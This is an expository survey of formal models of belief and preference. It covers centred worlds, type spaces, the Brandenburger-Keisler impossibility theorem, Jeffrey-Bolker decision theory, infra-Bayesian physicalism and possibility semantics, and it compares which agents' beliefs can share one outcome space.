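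These beliefs affect what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* discusses John Perry's example of a shopper who follows a trail around a supermarket to find whoever is making a mess. He stops when he realises that the torn sack is in his own cart. Another of Perry's characters, the madman Heimson, believes that he is David Hume. Lewis supposes that Heimson's mind matches Hume's in every relevant way and argues that the two must then believe the same thing. But Hume is right and Heimson is wrong, although they inhabit the same world, so what they both believe can't be a set of worlds.

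Centred worlds give Alice and Bob a common space. It may or may not be raining in each city, which gives four worlds, and each world has two positions, Oslo and Cairo, which gives eight centred worlds. "It is raining here" is a single event with four members, two at each position. Alice considers only the Oslo positions possible and Bob only the Cairo ones, so they share a space but no centred world is possible for both. *Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning about Agents in Multi-Agent Systems* (Singh and Khemani, 2020) allows for something similar, with one global structure in which agents may have access to separate regions.

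In this space, one centred world is actual for Alice and another for Bob, whereas in an ordinary outcome space exactly one world occurs. One of them can therefore give an event a probability of 0.9 while the other gives the same event 0.01, without the two disagreeing. To give them a joint distribution, we need worlds that specify a position for each agent. If each of them could be in either city, there are four worlds and four ways to place the two people, which makes sixteen combinations.

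For the gods, this requires some way to tell them apart other than by where they live. Philosophers called haecceitists would supply one, since they hold that there could be a second world exactly like the first except that the gods have traded places. Each god would then be uncertain which of the two worlds is actual, and positions would be unnecessary. Lewis replies that even a god who knew that the places had not been traded would still not know which of the two mountains in the actual world he lives on. "I am on the tallest mountain" expresses a different proposition depending on which god says it, and a god could know which of these propositions is true without knowing which one his own sentence expresses.

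Robert Stalnaker's position is in between. According to *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, he holds that describing an agent's state of belief requires centred worlds, but that what the agent believes is still a set of ordinary worlds. If he is right, a space of ordinary worlds can represent everything that several agents believe. If Lewis is right, such a space is enough only for agents who can replace "I", "here" and "now" with a name, a place and a date.

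## A space that includes every agent's beliefs about the others

A coin lies under a cup. Alice hasn't seen it, and she suspects that Bob looked at it while she was out of the room. A space with two worlds, heads and tails, can represent her uncertainty about the coin but not her uncertainty about Bob. To represent both, each world has to specify what Bob believes as well as how the coin landed. But Bob's beliefs, some of which are about Alice, are themselves a set of worlds or a distribution over worlds. Each world therefore has to specify each agent's beliefs about the whole space, so the definition of the space is circular.

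### Aumann's tautology

Can Alice be uncertain about which worlds Bob is able to tell apart? Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, answers that she can't. In his models, a world specifies everything that any agent might be uncertain about. This includes a list of the other worlds that Bob can't distinguish from it. If Alice were unsure about that list, the description of the world would be incomplete, and we should split the world into several, one for each possible list. In the coin example, this gives four worlds:

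| World | Coin | Did Bob look? | Worlds Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | yes | 1 |
| 2 | tails | yes | 2 |
| 3 | heads | no | 3, 4 |
| 4 | tails | no | 3, 4 |

In the two-world space, Alice doesn't know whether Bob's partition has one cell or two. In the four-world space, Bob's partition has three cells, and Alice is uncertain only about which cell contains the actual world.

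Aumann therefore considers it a tautology that the agents' partitions are common knowledge. He means "knowledge" in its everyday sense, because within the model agents know events, and a partition is not an event. He makes the same claim about the agents' prior probabilities, but treats their equality as a separate assumption. He adds that the tautology affects only how we interpret a model, because each agent decides using only its own partition and prior.

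Aumann's worlds also specify what every agent does. He argues that this still leaves the agents a choice, because the worlds express the view of an outside observer who doesn't know what the agents will choose. The agents have to take this view too. If Bob has seen heads, he has ruled out worlds 2, 3 and 4, but he still needs them to work out what Alice will do, because she hasn't ruled them out.

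The argument shows how to repair an incomplete description, but not that the repairs ever come to an end. Suppose Bob isn't sure whether Alice suspects him. None of the four worlds allows for this, because she suspects him in all of them, so we have to split them again. Then Alice may be unsure what Bob thinks about her suspicions, and so on. Aumann's conclusion holds if the worlds are complete descriptions, but whether a space of such descriptions can include every possible state of mind is a further question. (The firm's owner is a different kind of exception. He can't know the buyer's partition because he has never thought of innovations.)

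Aumann later constructed worlds from sentences. Each world is a maximal consistent set of sentences such as "Alice knows that Bob doesn't know that the coin landed heads". In a 1999 comment, Heifetz shows that these sentences don't determine the agents' partitions of the worlds. There are as many other sets of partitions consistent with all the sentences as there are sets of real numbers. The assumption that the agents commonly know one particular set of partitions is therefore meaningful, although the model can't express it.

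### Hierarchies and types

If the agents' beliefs are probabilities, Alice's first-order belief about the coin is her probability of heads. Her second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, each made up of a side of the coin and a probability that Bob might give to heads. Her third-order belief also covers Bob's second-order beliefs, and so on. Game theorists call this infinite sequence a hierarchy of beliefs. A hierarchy is coherent if its higher orders agree with its lower ones and the agent is certain of its own beliefs and of the other agents' coherence.

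Hierarchies are awkward to use because calculating an expected value requires a single distribution, and a hierarchy contains infinitely many. In 1967–68, the economist John Harsanyi proposed a more convenient representation, the type space. Each agent has a set of types, and a world consists of a state of nature (here, heads or tails) and one type for each agent. Each type has a single distribution over worlds, which assigns probability 1 to the agent having that type. According to Siniscalchi's *Epistemic Game Theory* (2007), Harsanyi thought the strength of type spaces was how easily they represent beliefs about beliefs.

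Suppose Alice has one type, *a*, and Bob has three. Type *b*₁ has seen heads, *b*₂ has seen tails and *b*₃ hasn't looked:

| Type | Distribution |
|---|---|
| *a* | ¼ each to "heads, *b*₁", "tails, *b*₂", "heads, *b*₃" and "tails, *b*₃" |
| *b*₁ | certain of heads |
| *b*₂ | certain of tails |
| *b*₃ | ½ to heads, ½ to tails |

All three of Bob's types are certain that Alice's type is *a*, since she has no other. These four distributions determine the agents' beliefs of any order. Alice gives heads a probability of ½. She gives ¼ to the coin being heads and Bob being certain of it, and ½ to Bob being evenly divided. She is also certain that Bob is certain that she has these beliefs. Bob is certain of the wrong outcome in two of the space's six worlds. In "tails, *b*₁", for example, he is certain of heads. A partition couldn't represent this error, because an agent's cell always contains the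 actual world.

In this type space, everyone is certain that Alice assigns probability ½ to Bob having looked. To include a Bob who wonders whether she trusts him, we would have to add a type of Alice that is certain he didn't look, types of Bob that are unsure which type she is, and perhaps types of Alice that are unsure about those new types of Bob. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) points out that any fixed type space may leave out types that exist only in a larger one. Leaving out the trusting Alice makes every type of Bob certain that she doesn't trust him, just as deleting the worlds with an innovation made the owner certain that there would be none.

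### The universal type space

Heifetz and Samet compare type spaces using maps called type morphisms. A type morphism sends each world in one space to a world in another with the same state of nature, and it preserves beliefs. The probability a type gives to the set of worlds sent into an event must equal the probability the corresponding type in the new space gives to that event. A type space is universal if every type space with the same states of nature has exactly one morphism into it. There is at most one universal type space, apart from relabelling.

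If Bob has two types with the same hierarchy, "cheerful" and "tired", the morphism into the universal space merges them, because their names don't affect what anyone believes. A type space without such duplicates is a subset of the universal one.

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that a universal type space exists if the states of nature form a compact topological space. Finite sets and the set of numbers from 0 to 1 are compact, but the set of all real numbers isn't. Mertens and Zamir also assumed that the functions in their models are continuous, so that similar types have similar beliefs. The universal space then consists of every combination of a state of nature with a coherent hierarchy for each agent. For the coin, it has as many worlds as there are real numbers.

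The hard part of the proof is turning a hierarchy into a single distribution. A coherent hierarchy determines probabilities for events that involve finitely many orders of belief. These probabilities must extend to a countably additive distribution over whole hierarchies, so the probability of the union of a growing sequence of events must be the limit of the events' probabilities. Compactness guarantees that this extension exists. Later authors replaced compactness with weaker topological conditions but kept the same strategy.

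Heifetz and Samet removed the topology, leaving only a set of states of nature and a collection of events. In this setting, they found a coherent hierarchy that doesn't extend to a countably additive distribution, so the set of all coherent hierarchies isn't always a type space. They therefore kept only the hierarchies that some type in some type space has. Each such type already has a countably additive distribution, which supplies the one its hierarchy needs in the new space. They proved that these hierarchies always form a universal type space.

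According to Pintér (2012), in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, Martin Meier proved that this space is also complete. In game theory, this means that every distribution over states of nature and Bob's types is the belief of some type of Alice, and vice versa. (The title of Pintér's paper seems to contradict Heifetz and Samet's example, and both can be right only if they define their terms differently.)

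Theorists have extended the construction to agents who are unaware of some contingencies. Schipper's survey covers this topic, as does Sander Heinsalu's *Universal type structures with unawareness* (2014). The extended structures use several spaces, as in the firm example, and are universal only for the vocabularies the modeller started with.

### Why knowledge has no universal space

No similar theorem holds for knowledge, where each agent has a partition instead of each type having a distribution. Heifetz and Samet (1998) prove in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* that there is no universal knowledge space if there are at least two agents and two states of nature, as with Alice, Bob and a coin toss.

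Their proof measures how complicated the knowledge in a space can get. It first divides the worlds by how the coin landed, then divides them further by what each agent knows about the coin, then by what each knows about the other's knowledge, and so on. The rank of the space is the number of these further steps after which the division stops changing. In the four-world table, the first division gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. One further step separates all four worlds, so the rank is 1.

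In some spaces, new divisions appear after every finite number of steps, and more appear after all the finite steps. Mathematicians number these later steps with infinite ordinals, starting with ω and then ω + 1, and the ordinals never run out. A map that preserves the coin and the agents' knowledge can't go from one space to another of lower rank. Heifetz and Samet construct a space for every ordinal rank, so for any space proposed as universal, there is another of higher rank with no such map into it.

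They explain the construction with a story about two drinkers. In each round, each agent is either sober or drunk. An agent who is sober in round 0 knows how the coin landed. An agent who is sober in round *n* + 1 knows whether the other was sober in round *n*. Both always know their own records, and both eventually give up and stay drunk for the rest of the finite rounds. In round ω, which comes after all the finite rounds, a sober agent knows whether the other gave up in an even or an odd round.

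Suppose Alice is drunk in every finite round, and Bob gave up in round 0. If she is sober in round ω, she knows that he gave up in some even round, but there is no round by which she knows he had given up. If she is drunk in round ω, she doesn't know whether he gave up in an even round. Her knowledge of every finite order is the same in both cases, so even all of it together doesn't determine whether she knows that he gave up in an even round. The same thing happens at every later limit.

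Numerical probabilities don't leave this gap. Consider the events "Bob gave up in an even round, no later than round n" for n = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each of which contains the one before it. Their union is the event "Bob gave up in an even round". If Alice's probabilities for the events in the sequence approach 0.9, countable additivity requires her to give the union a probability of 0.9. Knowing only which events she is certain of wouldn't be enough, because she could give each event in the sequence a probability below 1 and still be certain of the union.

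Heifetz and Samet trace the difference between the two results to continuity. In *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, they show that a universal space exists even if degrees of belief don't add up like probabilities, as long as they preserve the limits of growing and shrinking sequences of events. Knowledge preserves the limits of shrinking sequences but not of growing ones. *Hierarchies of knowledge* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) constructs a canonical partition space for every ordinal. Because there is no last ordinal, this sequence of spaces never ends.

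The example of the drinkers also helps explain Heifetz's objection to Aumann. Every sentence in Aumann's language has finite length, so the same sentences are true whether Alice is sober or drunk in round ω, but her partition cells differ between the two cases. The splitting of worlds can stop for any particular pair of agents, but no single space of partitions covers every pair.

### More sets of worlds than worlds

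A simpler counting argument also limits what a space can include. Following Hintikka and Stalnaker, let a set of worlds represent everything that Alice believes at noon. The argument has three premises:

1. There is a set *W* of all worlds, and it has at least two members.
2. For every non-empty set of worlds, there is a world in which Alice believes exactly that set at noon.
3. In any one world, there is only one set that is exactly what Alice believes at noon.

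By the third premise, Alice can't believe two different sets in the same world. So by the second premise, there must be at least as many worlds as non-empty sets of worlds. But *n* worlds have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, which is more than *n* whenever there are at least two worlds. By Cantor's theorem, an infinite set of worlds also has more non-empty subsets than worlds. Spreading the beliefs over several agents doesn't help in the infinite case, unless there are more agents than worlds.

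We can also identify a set that Alice never believes exactly. Call her mistaken in a world if that world isn't among those she considers possible there, and let *D* be the set of worlds where she is mistaken. Suppose that in some world *d* she believes exactly *D*. If *d* is in *D*, she is mistaken, so *d* isn't among the worlds she considers possible. But those are the worlds in *D*, so *d* isn't in *D* after all. If *d* isn't in *D*, she isn't mistaken, so *d* is among the worlds she considers possible, and it is in *D*. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction. (If Alice is never mistaken, *D* is empty. But then *w* is the only world where she could believe exactly {*w*}. This uses up every world, and none is left for the larger sets.)

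The philosopher David Kaplan raised a similar problem for the view that propositions are sets of worlds, using a single thought in place of Alice's total belief. For any proposition, it seems possible that somebody at a certain time is thinking that proposition and no other. If every set of worlds is a proposition, there must again be at least as many worlds as sets of worlds. The argument circulated for years before Kaplan published it in 1995, and David Lewis replied to it in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986).

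Lewis keeps the worlds and the sets but denies that every set could be the content of a thought. In his view, a state of mind gets its content from its role in connecting what a creature perceives, wants and does. Most sets of worlds are so miscellaneous that no state of mind could have a role that would give it such a set as its content. So there are far fewer thinkable propositions than sets, and the second premise is false. But Kaplan's complaint was partly about logic, and it seems odd for a formal theory of propositions to determine in advance which of them somebody could think.

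Lewis's reply is easy to accept for outcome spaces, because probability theory already distinguishes events, which have probabilities, from arbitrary sets of worlds. The universal type space for the coin has as many worlds as there are real numbers, and more sets of worlds than that. But a countable list of numbers can specify any countably additive distribution over the space's events, so there are only as many distributions as worlds. The space can therefore have a type for every distribution without violating Cantor's theorem.

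Brandenburger and Keisler report in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* that Meier found that universal spaces for finitely additive beliefs exist if the sets of worlds that count as events are suitably restricted, but not if every set of worlds has to be an event.

Lewis's reply doesn't explain every gap, though. "Alice is mistaken" describes the set *D* in three words, so *D* isn't miscellaneous. Even if we ignore the sets nobody could describe, there may still be simple statements that are never exactly what an agent believes.

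### The Brandenburger–Keisler theorem

Brandenburger and Keisler look for such statements in models with two agents. Each agent has its own set of states, and in each state it considers some of the other agent's states possible. Alice believes a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She assumes it if it is true in exactly those states, which makes it her strongest belief about him. A model is complete for a language if Alice can assume any statement in that language about Bob that is true in at least one of his states, and Bob can do the same for statements about Alice.

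If any set of states counts as a statement, no model is complete, by the same counting as before. Suppose Bob has two states. Alice then needs three states, one to assume each non-empty set of Bob's states. Bob in turn needs seven states to assume each non-empty set of hers, and she then needs 127. We can always give Alice a state for every set of Bob's states if we don't also require the reverse.

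The main theorem concerns languages that may have far fewer statements than this. It starts from a sentence that can't be true:

> Alice believes that Bob assumes that Alice believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose the sentence is true. If Alice believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is true. She therefore thinks his assumption is right, so she doesn't believe that it is wrong. If she doesn't believe that his assumption is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is false. She therefore thinks his assumption is wrong, so she does believe that it is wrong. This informal version relies on Alice knowing her own beliefs. The formal proof avoids this by replacing "Bob's assumption is wrong" with "Bob doesn't consider Alice's actual state possible".

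Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that no model is complete for its own first-order language, which describes the agents' states with "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". In every model, there is a gap at one or more of these statements:

- a statement that is true in all of an agent's states
- Bob rules out nothing
- Alice believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Bob believes that Alice believes that Bob rules out nothing
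- Alice believes that Bob's assumption is wrong
- Bob assumes that Alice believes that Bob's assumption is wrong

The gaps appear when the agents can describe the same belief relations that the modeller uses to describe them. A shortage of states isn't the cause, since the first-order language may have only countably many statements. If a language of that size doesn't mention the agents' beliefs about each other, and both agents have infinitely many states, it is easy to build a complete model by assigning a state to each statement.

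Leaving a state of mind out of a space is arguably no defect if that state is contradictory. This defence works for the sentence about Alice, since no model could make it true, but not for the last statement in the list. That statement can be true of Bob, and Alice can understand it but never believe it. It resembles G. E. Moore's "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which may be true even though the speaker can't sensibly believe it. So even a space with every consistent state of mind would include true statements about Bob that Alice could consider but not believe.

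The result also matters to game theorists who want to derive a game's solution from the players' beliefs without ruling out any beliefs in advance. Brandenburger and Keisler cite two such analyses that use complete models to justify backward induction, which solves a game by reasoning from its last move to its first. Both analyses have to restrict the language in which the players form their beliefs, which they do in effect through topological assumptions.

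Three changes avoid the impossibility. First, models exist in which each agent can believe, but not necessarily assume, every non-empty set of the other's states. For example, for each of Bob's states, Alice could have a state in which she is certain that Bob is in it. Second, models exist that are complete for a language without "not". Such a language can express that Alice considers possible a state in which Bob considers her actual state possible, but it can't express the negation, so the paradox can't be constructed. Third, in a model with a suitable topology, each agent can assume every non-empty compact set of the other's states.

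### Which beliefs fit in one space

Agents whose beliefs are countably additive probabilities can share a space that includes every belief they could have about a fixed list of facts and about one another. No space can include everything that agents could know if partitions represent their knowledge. Nor can a space include everything that they could assume in a language that describes their own beliefs and contains "not". A small space with either partitions or probabilities can still describe Alice, Bob and the cup, because it doesn't have to include everything that agents could know or assume.

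Even the universal type space is relative to a list of facts, much as a grand world is relative to a list. If Alice and Bob have beliefs about the weather as well as the coin, their universal space has to include both, and the universal space for the coin alone is a coarsening of that larger space.

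## Beliefs and preferences without possible worlds

Even the universal type space starts from a set of complete ways things might be. A theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker starts from propositions instead. An agent can have beliefs and preferences about going swimming, and about going swimming and getting cramp, without having any about a world specified in every detail.

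### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

The propositions form a Boolean algebra, a collection that contains "not *X*" whenever it contains *X*, and "*X* or *Y*" whenever it contains *X* and *Y*. It therefore contains a proposition *T* that is necessarily true and a proposition *F* that is necessarily false. The sixteen events in the modeller's space for the firm form one. Four of them are atoms, meaning that only *F* is more specific, and each atom describes a single world.

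Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that Bolker's algebras have no atoms. For every proposition except *F*, there is a more specific one that also isn't *F*, so no proposition describes a single world. The algebras are also complete, so they contain the disjunction of any set of their members, even an infinite one.

Every proposition except *F* has a probability *P* and a desirability *U*. If *X* and *Y* are incompatible, their probabilities add up, and

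*U*(*X* or *Y*) = [*P*(*X*)*U*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)*U*(*Y*)] / [*P*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)].

In Broome's example, a swim may bring on cramp. Suppose swimming without cramp has probability 0.36 and desirability 10, and swimming with cramp has probability 0.04 and desirability −20. The desirability of swimming is then (0.36 × 10 − 0.04 × 20) / 0.4 = 7. The −20 is itself an average. If one in a hundred swimmers with cramp drowns, it could come from −10 for surviving and −1,010 for drowning. We could divide "surviving" in turn, and so on without end. The traveller's value for dry weather was the same kind of average, but here the calculation never reaches worlds that cannot be divided further.

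Bolker proved that an agent has such a *P* and *U* if its preferences form a complete and continuous ranking and satisfy two axioms:

- **Averaging:** if *X* and *Y* are incompatible and the agent prefers *X*, then "*X* or *Y*" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between *X* and *Y*, all three rank equally.
- **Impartiality:** suppose *X* and *Y* are incompatible and equally desirable. To test whether they are equally probable, we combine each with a better or worse proposition *Z* and see whether the agent is indifferent between "*X* or *Z*" and "*Y* or *Z*". Every suitable *Z* must give the same answer.

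The preferences don't always determine the probabilities. Suppose an agent gives *X* and "not *X*" a probability of ½ each and desirabilities of 1 and −1, and finds nothing better than *X* or worse than "not *X*". Probabilities of ¾ and ¼ with desirabilities of ⅔ and −2 fit the same preferences. In general, if *T* has desirability 0, we can multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + *cU*, where *U* is its desirability, and divide *U* by the same factor without changing the preferences, as long as the factor is always positive. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, only *c* = 0 keeps the factor positive, so the probabilities are unique.

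### Actions as propositions

A 2025 essay, *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, compares the Jeffrey–Bolker framework with Savage's by two standards. Richness requires a model to include every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about itself. Austerity requires it to leave out whatever the agent thinks impossible. Savage's framework meets neither standard. Its acts are not events, so "I will take the train" has no probability. The agent must also rank acts it considers absurd, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin toss. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, "I will take the train" is a proposition, and joining propositions with "or" doesn't introduce new causes.

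Readers of the essay raised two points that weaken the contrast. One argued that Savage's framework can also be rich if we stretch the meanings of "state", "action" and "consequence". Another suggested adopting the desirability formula as an axiom instead of deriving it from Bolker's theorem. The formula works just as well in an algebra with atoms, so an agent could use it and still have worlds.

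Giving actions probabilities also creates a problem. Suppose you and your twin can each act nice or nasty. You get 5 if both of you are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that person gets 7 and the other gets 0. If you think your twin is 90% likely to do the same as you, being nice has a desirability of 4.5 and being nasty 1.6. Yet being nasty would get you more whatever your twin does, and your choice has no influence on hers. Broome answers by treating the theory as an account of value, not of decision, because learning that you were going to be nice would be good news. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates the framework from the rule for choosing, and notes that causal decision theorists have rules that use the same propositions.

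### A button that can always wait

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses the framework to oppose a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and utility is a function of worlds that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. So if the universe is made of quarks, the utility function of someone who values beauty must detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about, which makes tables and chairs as basic as quarks.

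His main example is a button you can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whenever you do it, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can calculate this utility from a complete record of the days. If a program gave an answer near −10 after reading 1,000 days without a press, it would give the same answer for a world where you press the button on day 1,001. If it never gave an answer without finding a press, it would run forever in the world where you never press the button.

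An agent can still calculate an expected utility. Suppose it gives "never" a probability of ½, day 1 a probability of ¼, day 2 a probability of ⅛, and so on. It starts with an expected utility of 0. After one day without a press, its probability that it will ever press the button is ⅓, and its expected utility is about −3.3. After three such days, the figures are 1/9 and about −7.8. The agent never has to evaluate a complete world. (It would also press the button immediately, since that is worth 10.)

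But somebody who believed in worlds could do the same calculation, using a utility function on worlds that no computer can evaluate. So the button is a problem for requiring utility functions to be computable, not for worlds. Demski later wrote that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by combining three claims: that one can define beliefs on events, that one can define utility on events, and that an uncomputable utility function seems less strange if utility is defined on events.

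### Kosoy's objections

In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that it is a mistake to tie an agent's values to the best current physics, because the agent would have to redefine them whenever the physics changed. But she thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at most a hint of a solution. It doesn't specify the language in which the agent constructs propositions, or how their desirability changes with observations. De Blanc's agent, which learns quantum mechanics after defining its goal in terms of atoms, would have the same trouble if its preferences were defined over an algebra of propositions about atoms. The axioms constrain how it values the propositions it already has, but don't determine how it should value new ones.

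Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, or that defining utility on events makes them manageable. Suppose somebody picks a program at random, and a machine presses the button on day *n* if the program stops after *n* steps. We can compute the probability of any finite record of days, but not the probability that the button is ever pressed. That probability is Chaitin's constant, the chance that a random program eventually stops. An agent could approach it from below by running more and more programs, but couldn't tell how close its estimate was. Demski hopes to handle such cases with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, but Kosoy remains unconvinced.

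### Values defined on computations

Kosoy's alternative keeps utility functions but applies them to which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe an agent whose hypotheses each combine beliefs about physics with beliefs about what computer programs output. Different hypotheses can use different spaces of physical states, such as atoms in one and quantum fields in another, but they all use the same list of programs. Because the agent's values depend on those programs, it doesn't need a map from new physical states to old ones. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent may have a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

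The bridge transform works out which programs the universe runs by comparing how the physical universe would be under different outputs of a program. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if the program's output were 1, and with probability 0.2 if the output were 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp were always on for 1 and always off for 0, the universe would certainly be running the program. The agent finds itself in the same way, by checking where the universe runs the agent's own program and with what inputs.

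If an agent of this kind wants diamonds, it wants the universe to run simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy accepts that such an agent does not distinguish a thing from a simulation of it.

A less welcome consequence is the monotonicity principle, under which an agent's preferences can never count the running of a program as bad, even if the program amounts to a suffering person. The bridge transform puts an upper limit only on the probability that a program isn't running, because a finer description of the universe might always reveal that it is. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. If it wanted a program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program was running, whatever the agent did. A selfish agent must also regard its own death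 as the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself as never harmful.

Kosoy and Appel call this odd, and suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be flawed, or that we may have to accept the consequences. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem follows from infra-Bayesianism with some reasonable extra assumptions, and isn't specific to physicalism.

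A 2025 follow-up, *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, removes the principle with a new bridge transform that assumes, roughly, that the universe runs no more programs than it has to. But the agent can now gain possibilities by becoming more certain. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs, and only one possible physical state. An agent with no idea what the output is will conclude that the universe isn't running the program. If it then becomes certain that the output is 1, it will conclude that the universe is running the program, a possibility it had ruled out. The theory still lacks results about how well such agents learn.

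The follow-up also claims that all physicalist agents define their rewards on the same domain, so we can ask directly whether two of them want the same thing. That domain would be a shared outcome space for values, although the agents' spaces of physical states might still differ. Sharing it depends on the agents having a common list of programs and valuing only computations. To use it, the firm's owner would have to express "there is a lawsuit" in terms of which programs the universe runs.

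### Stone's theorem

A mathematician can always construct worlds for an agent whose algebra has none. Marshall Stone proved that every Boolean algebra has the same structure as some collection of subsets of a set of points, which can serve as the worlds. "Not", "and" and "or" then work as they do for events.

The points are ultrafilters. *The complex of cuts in a Stone space* (2024) defines a filter as a set of propositions that contains "*X* and *Y*" whenever it contains both *X* and *Y*, contains everything its members imply, and doesn't contain every proposition. An ultrafilter is a filter that can't be made larger. For every proposition, it contains either the proposition or its negation, so it amounts to a complete and consistent story. The sixteen events about the firm have four ultrafilters, one for each world. The one for the world "both" consists of the eight events that contain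 that world.

The collection of all subsets of a set always has atoms (*Non-commutative Stone duality*, 2022), so an algebra without atoms can correspond only to some of the subsets of its points. For example, the statements about finitely many tosses in an endless series of coin tosses form an algebra without atoms. Its points, or ultrafilters, correspond to infinite sequences of heads and tails, but no statement about finitely many tosses describes only one sequence, so an agent limited to these statements can't single one out.

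In general, nobody can construct the points, which are ultrafilters, either. According to *Choice-free Stone duality* (Bezhanishvili and Holliday, 2021), Stone's representation requires a nonconstructive principle, which guarantees that the ultrafilters exist but gives no way to find them. The paper gives another representation that avoids this principle, but that representation doesn't show that every algebra is a collection of sets with the usual operations.

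Some of the points are also not ways things could be. Suppose an algebra contains "somebody presses the button eventually" and, for each *n*, "nobody presses it on day *n*". Any finite number of these propositions can be true together, so by the nonconstructive principle some ultrafilter contains all of them. That ultrafilter is a "world" in which somebody eventually presses the button but not on any particular day.

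The Jeffrey–Bolker framework allows possible worlds to underlie its propositions, and Broome describes propositions as sets of possible worlds. In his example of an algebra without atoms, propositions are sets of numbers between 0 and 1, and two sets count as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of total length zero. "The number is exactly ½" is therefore the same proposition as *F*. In his examples, desirabilities are averages of a utility function over these numbers, which are the worlds. Changing the function's value at a single number wouldn't change any average, so the agent's preferences don't determine the value of any particular world.

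### Possibilities that can always be refined

Another approach keeps the points but lets them leave some questions open. These incomplete points are called possibilities. The approach began with the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone in 1981, and *Possibility Semantics* (Holliday 2024) surveys its development. One possibility refines another if it settles everything the other settles in the same way, and perhaps more. *Algebraic Semantics for Relative Truth, Awareness, and Possibility* (2019) explains Humberstone's two conditions: refining a possibility never reverses what it has settled, and any question it leaves open can be settled either way by refining it further.

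Truth then depends on refinements:

- A possibility makes "not *X*" true if none of its refinements makes *X* true.
- It makes "*X* or *Y*" true if each of its refinements has a further refinement that makes *X* or *Y* true. (Every possibility counts as a refinement of itself.)

For example, a possibility that settles only that the first toss is heads makes "the second toss is heads or tails" true without making either alternative true. In a possible world, by contrast, an "or" statement is true only if one of its alternatives is true.

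This lets us represent "lawsuit, innovation unspecified", which didn't fit in an ordinary outcome space, as a possibility that "both" and "lawsuit only" refine. Its probability is the sum of theirs. But this possibility doesn't describe the owner's unawareness. It makes "there is an innovation or there isn't" true and leaves open which, whereas in Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's lawsuit space the question of whether there is an innovation doesn't arise.

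If there are only finitely many possibilities, refining one repeatedly must end at a possibility with no further refinements, which is a world. *Possibility Frames and Forcing for Modal Logic* (2025) states that finite models of this kind are equivalent to models with worlds with respect to the logic of necessity and possibility. Whether this also holds for all of Humberstone's infinite models is an open question. Holliday shows that in more general infinite models, possibilities can characterise some logics that worlds can't.

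Leaving out worlds can also change what is true. Suppose the possibilities are finite records of the days on which someone has or hasn't pressed Demski's button. Any record without a press has a refinement in which someone presses it the next day. If we extend the rule for "or" to an endless list, "someone presses it on day 1, or day 2, or day 3, and so on" is true before the first day, and "nobody ever presses it" is true in none of the records. An agent that gives "never" a probability of ½ therefore needs an extra possibility in which nobody ever presses the button. That possibility needn't be a complete world, because it can leave the weather and everything else open, but no finite record of days implies it.

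### Sharing an algebra

Two agents can share a domain of propositions without sharing any worlds, but their models still have to fit together. If a model merges worlds, its events form a smaller algebra inside the larger one, as the owner's four events do among the modeller's sixteen. The owner's algebra and the buyer's have only *T* and *F* in common. If a model rules out worlds, propositions that differ only in those worlds become the same proposition. For example, an owner who has ruled out a fire treats "there is a fire" as equivalent to *F*. For finite spaces, maps between sets of worlds correspond exactly to maps between algebras.

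Broome considers a group of people who all have preferences over one atomless algebra. This assumes some agreement, because the averaging axiom doesn't allow any proposition except *F* to have probability zero. If *Y* had probability zero, "*X* or *Y*" would be as desirable as *X*, even for a person who preferred *X* to *Y*. One person can drop the propositions they consider impossible, but people who share an algebra must all drop the same ones.

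Broome then asks when the group can have preferences that satisfy the axioms and respect everything its members agree on. Under two strong assumptions, this is possible only if all the members have the same probabilities, and the group's desirabilities are then sums of theirs. The first assumption is that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. The second is that, for any prospect and any person, some other prospect is just as good or bad for that person and neutral for everyone else. Broome finds the second assumption implausible, because it requires something as bad as nuclear war for one person but neutral for everyone else.

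Without the assumption about limits, the group can even have probabilities that none of its members share. Broome gives an example with two people, whom we can call Alice and Bob, and four incompatible propositions that cover every case:

| Proposition | Alice's and Bob's probability | Alice's desirability | Bob's desirability | Group's probability | Group's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
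| 1 | ¼ | −1 | −1 | ¼ | −1 |
| 2 | ¼ | −1 | 1 | ⅛ | 0 |
| 3 | ¼ | 1 | 1 | ¼ | 1 |
| 4 | ¼ | 1 | −1 | ⅜ | 0 |

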